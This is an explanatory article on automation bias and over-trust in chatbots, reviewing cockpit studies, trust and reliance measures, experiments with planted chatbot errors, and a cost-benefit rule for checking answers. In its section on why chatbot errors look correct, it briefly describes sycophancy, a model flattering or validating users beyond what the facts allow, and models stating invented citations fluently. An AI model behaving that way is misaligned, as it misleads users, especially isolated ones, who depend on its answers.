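# Automation bias and over-trust in chatbots among isolated and vulnerable users

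## What automation bias, trust and reliance mean

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own sound judgement. Psychologists began using the term in the 1990s in studies of pilots and cockpit computers. It can also affect anyone who acts on an answer from a chatbot, a program that replies in ordinary written language.

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman who lives alone has a cold and asks a chatbot whether she can add a sachet of cold remedy to the paracetamol she is already taking. Within seconds, it answers that the two go well together and that she should drink plenty of fluids. But the remedy also contains paracetamol. The small print on the box lists it and warns against combining the sachets with other products that contain the drug. She does not check the box, and for two days she takes far more paracetamol than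 she realises.

This counts as automation bias because the box in her hand gave her good evidence, and she let the answer on the screen override it. If a neighbour had given her a loose sachet with no label, she would have had nothing to check the answer against. Her mistake would then have been only over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong output or handing over a decision that one should have kept. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but a person can also over-rely on a system out of ignorance, without any bias.

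### The cockpit experiments

By the 1990s, airliners carried computers that planned fuel-efficient routes, navigated and diagnosed faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied what pilots did when such a computer was wrong. They defined the bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one usually works because the computer is usually right.

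An error of commission happens when a person follows wrong advice from an automated aid, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. The woman with the cold made an error of commission. If she had asked only how to soothe a sore throat, and the reply had recommended the sachets without saying what was in them, missing the double dose would have been closer to an error of omission.

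Mosier and colleagues had pilots of computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. In another study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine because of such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle.

On its own, that result does not show that the computer caused the mistakes, because busy pilots also miss things without one. Skitka added a control group in a later series of experiments, reported to NASA in *Automation*. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep two symbols aligned, pressed a button each time their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated monitor, which announced events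 and recommended what to press. Skitka told these students that the monitor could miss events or give faulty directions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The monitor missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong direction on another six.

Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag. Students without it, who had the same gauges, missed 0.18. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but a mean of 2.44 misses gives 59 per cent.) When the monitor gave a wrong instruction, the aided students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

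Yet in Skitka's figures the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. On the 88 events where the monitor worked properly, the aided students gave about eleven more correct responses (83.03 against 71.85). That lead shrank by a little over two on the events where the monitor stayed silent and by about four where it gave wrong directions, because the monitor led students into errors that the unaided group hardly ever made.

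The students underestimated the monitor's reliability but still followed it into errors that a glance at a gauge would have prevented. It was 94 per cent reliable, both in flagging events and in the directions it gave, but they put it at 81 to 82 per cent. Students who felt that the monitor let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong directions, with a correlation of 0.66. That figure comes from a questionnaire that 39 students filled in after the flights, so some of them may have been explaining their own lapses.

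Skitka tested 144 students, 48 flying alone and the rest in pairs, and found that a second crew member made no difference to either type of error. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of six silent events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directions. Telling students that they must verify every direction did not reliably help either, but a specific warning about the two types of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so the study doesn't show that a second person never helps, but it is evidence against assuming that another person in the room will catch the machine's mistakes.

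Later laboratory work suggests that people make errors of commission in different ways. Some never look at the contradicting information, some look at it and discount it, and others look at it without taking it in. The last problem is harder to fix because people feel they have checked.

### Misuse, disuse and algorithm aversion

People also fail in the opposite direction. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the pair of failures the names that researchers still use. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause of it: after enough of them, people stop listening to the alarm. (They added a further term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a job without thinking about the people left to do the rest of it.)

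*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused automation when they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. An example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have improved their work.

Algorithm aversion is a well-known psychological form of disuse. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied people choosing between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. People who had watched the algorithm perform became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

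The aversion finding can be reconciled with automation bias because it concerns what people do after they see an algorithm err, not how often they use algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) makes this point, noting that readers have often mistaken the finding for a general law that people dislike algorithms. It also reports that people favour algorithmic over human judgement. Together, the findings suggest that people start out willing to follow an algorithm and become less willing when they see it make mistakes. Many of a chatbot's mistakes, however, go unnoticed. The woman with the cold gets better, never learns about the double dose, and has no reason to trust the next answer less.

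### Trust and reliance

People use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably in everyday speech, and for a long time much of the research did too. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will further one's aims when the outcome is uncertain and failure could cause one harm. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or handing it a decision. Lee and See place the two in a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other factors can interfere at each step. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because he is overworked.

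Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, make the stronger claim that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. The woman with the cold might say in a survey that she does not much trust chatbots, yet she relied on one because it was midnight, her head hurt, and the answer was available.

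*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings account for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. A study that only asks people whether they trust or rely on a chatbot therefore leaves most of how they use it unexplained. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reached a similar view in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Someone can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, and the score does not show whether they can tell its good advice from its bad.

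Over-trust means trusting a system more than its reliability on the task warrants, and distrust means trusting it less. Calibration is the match between trust and reliability. Researchers also use the word for the match between the confidence a model expresses and how often its answers are right. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A user who expects about 90 correct answers is well calibrated, one who expects 99 over-trusts it, and one who expects 60 distrusts it and will probably reject good advice.

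A user whose trust is well calibrated on average still does not know which ten answers are wrong. Lee and See therefore add specificity, the degree to which a person's trust attaches to particular functions of a system. A user with specific trust might accept a chatbot's soup recipe but check a tenancy deadline elsewhere. Specific trust is hard to achieve with a product that answers every kind of question in the same manner. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that such versatility can create an illusion of universal competence.

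### Dependence, loneliness and isolation

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, which happens on a single occasion, from overdependence, a lasting pattern in which a person substitutes the system for their own judgement and learning. Each can contribute to the other, but either can occur alone. For example, someone who uses a chatbot once a year may accept a wrong answer without question. A person who drafts every letter with a chatbot may be losing the ability to write one, even if they read each draft carefully.

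Emotional dependence, by contrast, means needing a chatbot for comfort or company and feeling distressed when it is unavailable. It does not necessarily involve accepting wrong answers. A man might talk to a chatbot every evening and feel bereft when the service goes down, but still check everything it produces about his heart tablets with a pharmacist. Ibrahim and colleagues say more research is needed on whether people who grow attached to a chatbot also become more willing to accept its factual claims.

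Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the social contact they have and the contact they want. Social isolation is having few social contacts, whether or not the person feels lonely. A widower who sees his daughter once a fortnight and likes it that way is isolated but not lonely, while a student can feel lonely even in a crowded hall of residence.

Isolation and loneliness could lead to over-reliance in different ways. Isolation removes other people who might have suggested checking the chatbot's answer, while loneliness might change how a person feels about the chatbot, and so how much they want to believe it. A study that measures only one of these cannot show how the other affects reliance.

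### Why a chatbot's errors look like its correct answers

Today's chatbots run on language models, which break text into tokens, roughly words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next, given the conversation so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training on a vast body of writing, followed by further training that rewards the kinds of answers the developers want. Many chatbots also search the web or work through intermediate steps before they reply, which makes them right more often, but they still produce the reply token by token.

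The model produces true and false sentences about paracetamol by this same procedure, so nothing in the wording marks the false ones. It learned from text in which people state facts in complete, confident sentences, and its mistakes take the same form. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that models present invented material in the same fluent, often confident language as everything else, so readers have little to help them spot it. They give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. The citations looked like real ones, and apparently nobody had checked beyond that.

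Four properties of chatbot text recur in the research on why people defer to it:

- Fluency is how easily a text is read and understood. People can mistake it for a sign that the text is true.
- A hedge is wording that signals uncertainty, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure".
- Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or good advice allow.
- Anthropomorphism belongs to the reader rather than the text: it is the attribution of intentions, feelings or a mind to something that is not human, a habit people showed even with ELIZA, a simple chat program of the 1960s.

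Skitka's students had gauges that were always right a few centimetres from the faulty prompt, and most of them still followed most of the wrong directions. A chatbot user seldom has a reliable reference beside the answer, so to check it she has to leave the conversation, find another source and judge whether that source is any better.

### Measuring reliance

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

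weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If someone guesses that a drive will take four hours, reads a chatbot's estimate of six, and settles on five, the weight of advice is (5 − 4) / (6 − 4), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. It also doesn't measure whether the person was right to follow the advice, since a weight of 1 would be correct here if the drive takes six hours but a mistake if it takes four.

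For questions with a right answer, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, devised measures that do take the truth into account. The person answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Schemmer and colleagues set aside every case in which the person and the AI agreed at the outset, because agreement reveals nothing about who relied on whom. Two shares remain:

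- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person resisted and stayed right.

A perfect user would score 100 per cent on both measures. Low relative AI reliance is disuse. Low relative self-reliance comes closest to automation bias as defined above, because it means that people who had the right answer often gave it up.

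Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from software. When the software gave no explanations, participants who had started out wrong switched to correct advice 29.6 per cent of the time, and those who had started out right resisted wrong advice 71.9 per cent of the time. When the software also highlighted the words behind its verdict, switching rose to 38.9 per cent, a change of borderline statistical significance, while resistance hardly changed. Participants were more inclined to keep their first answer than to defer to the software, but much of that reluctance was justified because the researchers had picked the reviews so that the software was wrong on half of them.

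In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which used a different task, participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. These rates are lower than Schemmer's 71.9, but not directly comparable, because they cover all wrong advice, including cases where the person may have had no idea of the right answer.

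An example with 100 hypothetical questions shows how the measures relate to accuracy. The user and the AI are both right on 64 questions, only the AI is right on 26, only the user on 6, and neither on 4. Working alone, the user would score 70 and the AI 90. The table gives the number of correct final answers for three ways of using the AI, assuming the final answer is always wrong when both start out wrong.

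| | Questions | Never follows | Always follows | Follows selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Only the AI right | 26 | 0 | 26 | 20 |
| Only the user right | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total correct** | **100** | **70** | **90** | **87** |
| Switches to a correct AI | | 0% | 100% | 77% |
| Resists a wrong AI | | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The person who always follows the advice scores 90 but accepts all six bad answers that she could have caught. The selective user thinks harder and catches three of the six, but she also rejects six good answers, so she scores 87. A person can therefore over-rely on advice and still get a good total score, as Skitka's students did.

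To beat the AI, a user must reject more bad answers than good ones. There are only six bad answers here, so anyone who rejects six or more of the 26 good ones cannot come out ahead, however well they judge the rest. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch, and each good answer wrongly rejected cancels a larger share of the possible gain. Schoeffer and colleagues make the same argument in general terms, and it is the best case for simply following a good system. But a total score counts every error equally. If one of the six bad answers is about the cold remedy and the 26 good ones are about trivia, the person with 87 may have ended up with a much better result.

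The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on the definition. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used what they call the traditional view, which counts any acceptance of a wrong answer as over-reliance, even when the person was wrong to begin with. If the selective user ends up with the AI's answer on the four questions that neither she nor the AI got right, the traditional view counts her as over-relying on seven of the AI's ten errors, or 70 per cent. By Schemmer's count she gives way on three of six, or 50 per cent. Two papers could therefore report different rates for the same behaviour.

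Another weakness of the two-step method for studying chatbots is that it makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this method. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no independent first step, and that people may cling to their first answer once they have given it. Both objections apply to someone who opens a chatbot because she does not know the answer. Many of the questions people ask, such as whether to forgive a brother or leave a job, may also have no correct answer to score against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises this difficulty for personal and moral advice, where researchers can observe whether people follow a recommendation but often cannot establish that following it was a mistake.

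## How often people follow chatbots, and when they should check

Researchers who study how people respond to a chatbot's mistakes usually plant the mistakes themselves, so that they know exactly which answers are wrong. Their results show what people do when they get a wrong answer, but not how often that happens in daily life. The results are more worrying if it happens often.

### Planted errors in puzzles

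Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could use a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) inside the questionnaire as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short, confident explanation. Participants didn't have to commit to an answer before seeing the chatbot's, so the experiment is closer to ordinary use than the two-step method.

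Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. Those two figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

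Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, such as a sum, and keeps reasoning about the rest. They also propose that AI now acts as a third system of human thought, beside intuition and deliberation. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Before You Think* that this theory faces significant challenges as it stands, and they defend a rival one. The rates at which people follow AI answers do not depend on which theory is right.

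"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of the cases Shaw and Nave counted. They applied it whenever someone opened the chat, received a wrong answer and gave that answer, which would include a person who worked through the explanation and found it convincing. The planted answer was also the one people are already tempted to give to the puzzle, so some participants would have given it without any help.

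A rough estimate assumes that people who left the chat closed did as well as the unaided group, which is about what Shaw and Nave found in later experiments for people who seldom used it. On that assumption, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer solved only about 19 per cent of those puzzles, when they might have solved 46 per cent on their own. They followed the chatbot on 80 of every 100 such puzzles, and it led them to miss a right answer on about 27. They would probably have been wrong on the other 53 anyway. All 80 are over-reliance in the broad sense, but only the 27 clearly involve people giving up sound judgement of their own.

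Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. When asked afterwards how sure they were of their answers, people with the chatbot averaged 77.0 per cent and people without it 65.3. Those who had been given more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In a later experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle, and the gap was smaller, at 82.2 per cent with the chatbot available and 77.5 without it. Confidence did not differ significantly between puzzles where the chatbot was right and puzzles where it was wrong. Confidence ratings were still somewhat informative, since a rating ten points higher went with 22 per cent better odds of being correct.

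Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments to see what would change the follow rates. In one, they gave half the participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the other, they paid half the participants 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
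| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles, but there was no reliable sign that it made them worse at telling good advice from bad. Payment and feedback together made them better at telling the two apart. They rejected more of the wrong answers and slightly fewer of the right ones, whereas general distrust of the chatbot would have led them to reject more of both. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects. People usually don't get this feedback outside a laboratory.

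### Errors in everyday tasks

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people tasks more typical of chatbot use than puzzles. Participants answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot whose replies contained plausible planted errors, while the researchers recorded every click, scroll and keystroke.

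People who caught more of the errors tended to read the task carefully before they began and to edit what they pasted. Those who caught fewer errors copied whole sections at once. Some of them hesitated over a wrong reply and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, then accepted the reply anyway. This was more than minimal scrutiny, but they were checking with the same chatbot that had made the mistake. These patterns are correlations, and Liu and colleagues set a time limit and told participants to use the chatbot, which may have encouraged copying.

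### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

A good course should stop people from following chatbots' wrong answers if they do so only because they don't know that chatbots make mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

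Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three other doctors graded each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians who received recommendations without planted errors averaged 84.9 per cent, and those who received recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5 per cent in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second, and the adjusted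 gap was 18.3 points.

Part of that gap comes from receiving less good advice, not from automation bias. One group had good advice on six cases and the other on only three, so a physician in the second group who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had less help. Separating the two effects would require a third group with no chatbot, like the people who worked alone in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The trial also didn't include physicians without the training, who might have done worse. It does show that even after 20 hours of training, these doctors did substantially worse when the model was wrong.

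Long experience in the subject seems to help more, though not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly.

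### Personal advice

People also ask chatbots about their health worries, jobs and marriages. Researchers would find it harder to plant wrong answers on these topics, and doing so would be unethical if it caused harm. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, instead measured how many people acted on ordinary advice, good or bad.

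The trial had 2,302 participants, chosen to be representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem of their own with GPT-4o. A control group spent the time talking to the same model about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group.

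The control figure is high for a chat about hobbies. The chatbot gave tips in those chats too, and a tip to try a new watercolour brush is easy to follow. Some people may also say yes to a question like this because it seems polite. The 16-point difference is therefore a better measure of the influence of personal advice than the 75.6 per cent alone. Luettgau and colleagues also varied how the chatbot worked. Giving it the participant's personal details raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, while prompting it to put more emphasis on safety or make more specific suggestions made no reliable difference.

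To see whether people were more careful when more was at stake, the researchers had a language model rate how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. People still followed more than 60 per cent of the advice rated high or very high. Those with the most severe problems followed 62 per cent, the lowest rate for any level of severity.

Luettgau and colleagues' estimate pointed towards less following at higher stakes, and its interval only just included zero, so the data do not fully support their conclusion that users did not adjust their reliance to the stakes. The rates also combine people who acted at once with people who first talked it over with a friend or a doctor. And high-stakes advice can be sound, so following it is not necessarily a mistake, as when someone takes a suggestion to have a lump examined.

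The rates are self-reported and follow a single conversation that came with a warning to treat the advice with caution. The researchers also used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. Relying on the filtered advice was mostly reasonable, so the trial does not measure how often people over-rely on chatbots. It shows that a short chat with a machine can lead a large share of people to act, which would matter a good deal if the advice were bad.

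### A month of judging news with a chatbot

People who use a chatbot regularly might learn to catch mistakes themselves, or they might stop checking for them. Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). They used news items made up of a headline and a picture, half of them real and half fabricated. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged four items alone, discussed the same four with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the correct verdict, and then judged new items without it.

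Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while people had the chatbot's help. People who started out wrong changed their verdict in 81 per cent of conversations, and people who started out right almost always kept theirs. Deferring to the chatbot was a good policy here because Rani and colleagues had tested it beforehand and dropped the six items it misjudged.

The finding that drew attention was that people scored 15.3 points lower on new items without the chatbot at the end of the week 4 session than at the end of the first session. Almost all of the decline was on fabricated items. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a fall from the level before the study started, but the researchers compared the ends of the two sessions. When people judged items at the start of a session, before that day's chatbot use, they were only 6.8 points less accurate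 in week 4 than in the first week, a difference that chance could explain.

People seem to have done worse just after using the chatbot and mostly recovered before the next session, which looks more like tiredness or a temporary lapse in vigilance than a lost skill. The study had no group that did the same tasks unaided, so fatigue, boredom or a harder batch of items in the last week could explain the results.

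The more reliable finding is that participants showed no sign of getting better at reaching the correct verdict themselves, even after a month of hearing it argued at length for item after item. Yet about a quarter of them came to believe that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes.

### When checking pays

Checking every answer would use up most of the time that a chatbot saves. A simple calculation shows when a check is worth making. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if the error goes uncaught, and c the cost of the check. A person who does not check expects to lose p × L. A person who checks pays c, and still loses L if the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so she expects to lose c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the better choice when

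p × d × L > c

Suppose a chatbot tells a man that the recycling centre is open on Sunday. The chance that this is wrong is 0.1, and a wasted trip would take 100 minutes. He can check the council's website in three minutes, but it is often out of date, so he would catch an error only half the time. Checking saves him 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 minutes on average and takes 3, so he should check.

The check is only just worthwhile. If the chatbot were wrong one time in twenty, the expected saving would drop to 2.5 minutes, and he should load the car without checking. At the original error rate, the check is not worthwhile if the trip takes less than an hour. As models improve, fewer everyday answers will be worth checking.

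The quality of the check matters as much as the quality of the answer. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure takes only a few seconds, but d may also be close to zero, as it was for the hesitant participants in Liu and colleagues' study. The cost of checking, c, tends to be higher for someone who has nobody nearby to ask. In medicine, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI system's output when it is harder to verify. This follows the rule if only c goes up, but it is bad policy if the answers hardest to verify are also most often wrong.

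The rule leaves out one cost, which is that a check can lead a person to abandon a right answer. Let f be the chance of that when the chatbot is right, and suppose the mistake also costs L. Checking then pays only when

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × L > c

If the out-of-date website would stop the man from making 3 per cent of the trips he should make, the second term is 0.9 × 0.03 × 100 = 2.7 minutes. The net saving falls from 5 minutes to 2.3, so the three-minute check is no longer worth doing.

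### The case for deferring

The strongest reason to defer to a model is that, as it improves, a user who overrules it is more likely to reject a right answer, as in the earlier example of 100 questions.

Even doctors can gain little from access to a model that diagnoses better than they do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half with a language model and half with conventional resources only. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model may have overruled it when it was right, or prompted it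 less well than the researchers did. The trial used a 2024 model, and current models are much stronger.

Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, describes a similar pattern in other research. Where AI alone did better than people, adding a human to check its work made the results worse. The formula's term for abandoned right answers would produce this effect, because a checker who knows less than the system has a high f.

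Even Shaw and Nave's figures support having the chatbot. If the success rates in their first experiment held steady, the chatbot would have to get nearly two thirds of the puzzles wrong before people did better alone. If it got one in ten wrong, people using it would solve about 67 per cent.

The participants also had some reason to trust the chatbot. Without interference, current chatbots rarely get puzzles like these wrong, and nobody had told the participants that this one would be wrong half the time. Someone who follows 80 per cent of a chatbot's wrong answers accepts 40 errors per 100 questions if it is wrong half the time, but fewer than two if it is wrong on two questions in 100. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

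This is a good argument for deferring on most questions, but not all, because some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose that a chatbot is wrong about combining medicines once in 200 times. Reading the box takes the woman with the cold one minute and would catch the error nine times in ten. If the harm from a double dose (L) is equivalent to losing 5,000 minutes, about three and a half days, the check saves her 0.005 × 0.9 × 5,000 = 22.5 minutes on average. The chatbot would have to be more than twenty times as reliable before it made sense to skip the check. Minutes are a crude measure of liver damage, and a more realistic figure for L would strengthen the case for reading the box.

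Errors also cluster. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, with an error rate of 2.5 per cent on 80 easy questions and 40 per cent on 20 hard ones, and that d, L and c are the same as in the recycling centre example. A person who knows only the average error rate will check every answer, spending 300 minutes to save 500, for a net gain of 200 minutes. If she knows which questions are hard, she can check only those and accept the other 80 answers unchecked. She then spends 60 minutes to save 400, for a net gain of 340.

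It is difficult to know which questions are hard. Before their study, Rani and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a small set of news items. It judged every item correctly when it had the picture and a web search, but only 43 per cent with the same prompt and picture and no search. A person reading the verdict may not know whether the chatbot searched the web. Unpaid participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment were also poor at noticing errors, following wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

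### Advice on questions with no agreed answer

If a question has no correct answer, such as whether to forgive a brother, p has no clear meaning. A record of accuracy therefore can't justify deferring to the chatbot the way it can for questions about recycling centres or diagnoses. The user can only judge the advice by the reasons the chatbot gives.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish two ways advice can change a person's mind. The chatbot's reasons may persuade her, so that she understands the question better and could defend her answer. Or she may change her view because the chatbot said so, without learning anything she could use next time.

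In three studies, Landes and colleagues gave people advice on everyday moral dilemmas. Participants in the first study rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models persuaded them just as much. In the second, which used a real language model, neither the model's past performance nor its perceived trustworthiness affected how much it persuaded people. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) similarly reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human moral advisers more but still shifted their judgements towards an AI system's advice.

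In the third study, a language model gave good reasons for its recommendation, obviously absurd reasons or no reasons. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a recommendation without reasons did, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues infer that people decide whether to defer to each reply separately, accepting advice that seems good enough and resisting advice that is plainly silly.

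That would make a chatbot's reasons a weak safeguard in practice. People read them closely enough to notice nonsense, but apparently can be persuaded without them. Another possible explanation is that a bare recommendation prompts some people to think, and they come up with good reasons of their own before changing their minds. A count of changed judgements would not distinguish them from people who simply took the chatbot's word for it.

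## Fluent and confident wording

Landes and colleagues found that a recommendation without reasons persuaded people about as well as one with good reasons. The wording of an answer may partly explain this. Chatbot answers are typically easy to read and sound confident, and psychologists had evidence long before chatbots that each of these qualities makes a claim more believable.

### Why easy text feels true

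Readers notice, without thinking about it, how easy a sentence is to read. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Readers who know little about a subject can still sense how easily a claim reads. That ease makes the claim feel familiar, and because familiar claims have mostly turned out to be true, this one seems true as well. Readers aren't aware of making this inference.

Repeating a sentence is the simplest way to make it easier to process, and it also makes people believe the sentence more, which is known as the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino demonstrated this in 1977 by having college students rate the truth of plausible trivia statements, some true and some false, on a seven-point scale in three sessions two weeks apart. Each session had 60 statements, 20 of which appeared in all three. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6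 and then 4.7, while ratings of the others stayed about level. Repetition raised the ratings of both true and false statements.

Half a point is a modest gain, and repetition could also have produced it by making students think they had read the statement somewhere reliable. Reber and Schwarz avoided this problem in 1999 by showing each statement once and changing only the colour of the print. People were more likely to judge a statement true when the colour made it easy to read.

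Fluency is a reasonable cue to a human writer's knowledge, because someone who doesn't understand tax usually writes muddled paragraphs about it. A language model writes smoothly about tax whether or not it has the rules right, and Ibrahim and colleagues add that models reproduce other outward marks of expertise, such as citations and an orderly structure. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* compares a language model to a doctor who knows how a diagnosis sounds from reading millions of patient reports but has never seen a body.

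This account is plausible, but much of it extrapolates from research on trivia statements. The main experiments on how people read chatbot answers vary the answer's length or how confident it sounds, but not how easy it is to read.

Fluent wording makes readers a little more likely to believe an answer, whether it is right or wrong. Making chatbots write clumsily would not solve the problem, because it would also lower belief in correct answers.

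### Confidence as a stand-in for knowledge

A listener who can't check a claim can still hear how sure the speaker is. People tend to sound surer when they know what they are talking about, so she believes confident speakers more than hesitant ones. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic.

Suppose a neighbour answers 100 questions about local buses and gets 70 right. She sounds sure on 56 of the 70 right answers and on only 6 of the 30 wrong ones. That makes 90 per cent of her 62 sure-sounding answers right, compared with 37 per cent of her 38 hesitant ones. Anyone who believes her when she sounds sure and checks the timetable when she doesn't will do well.

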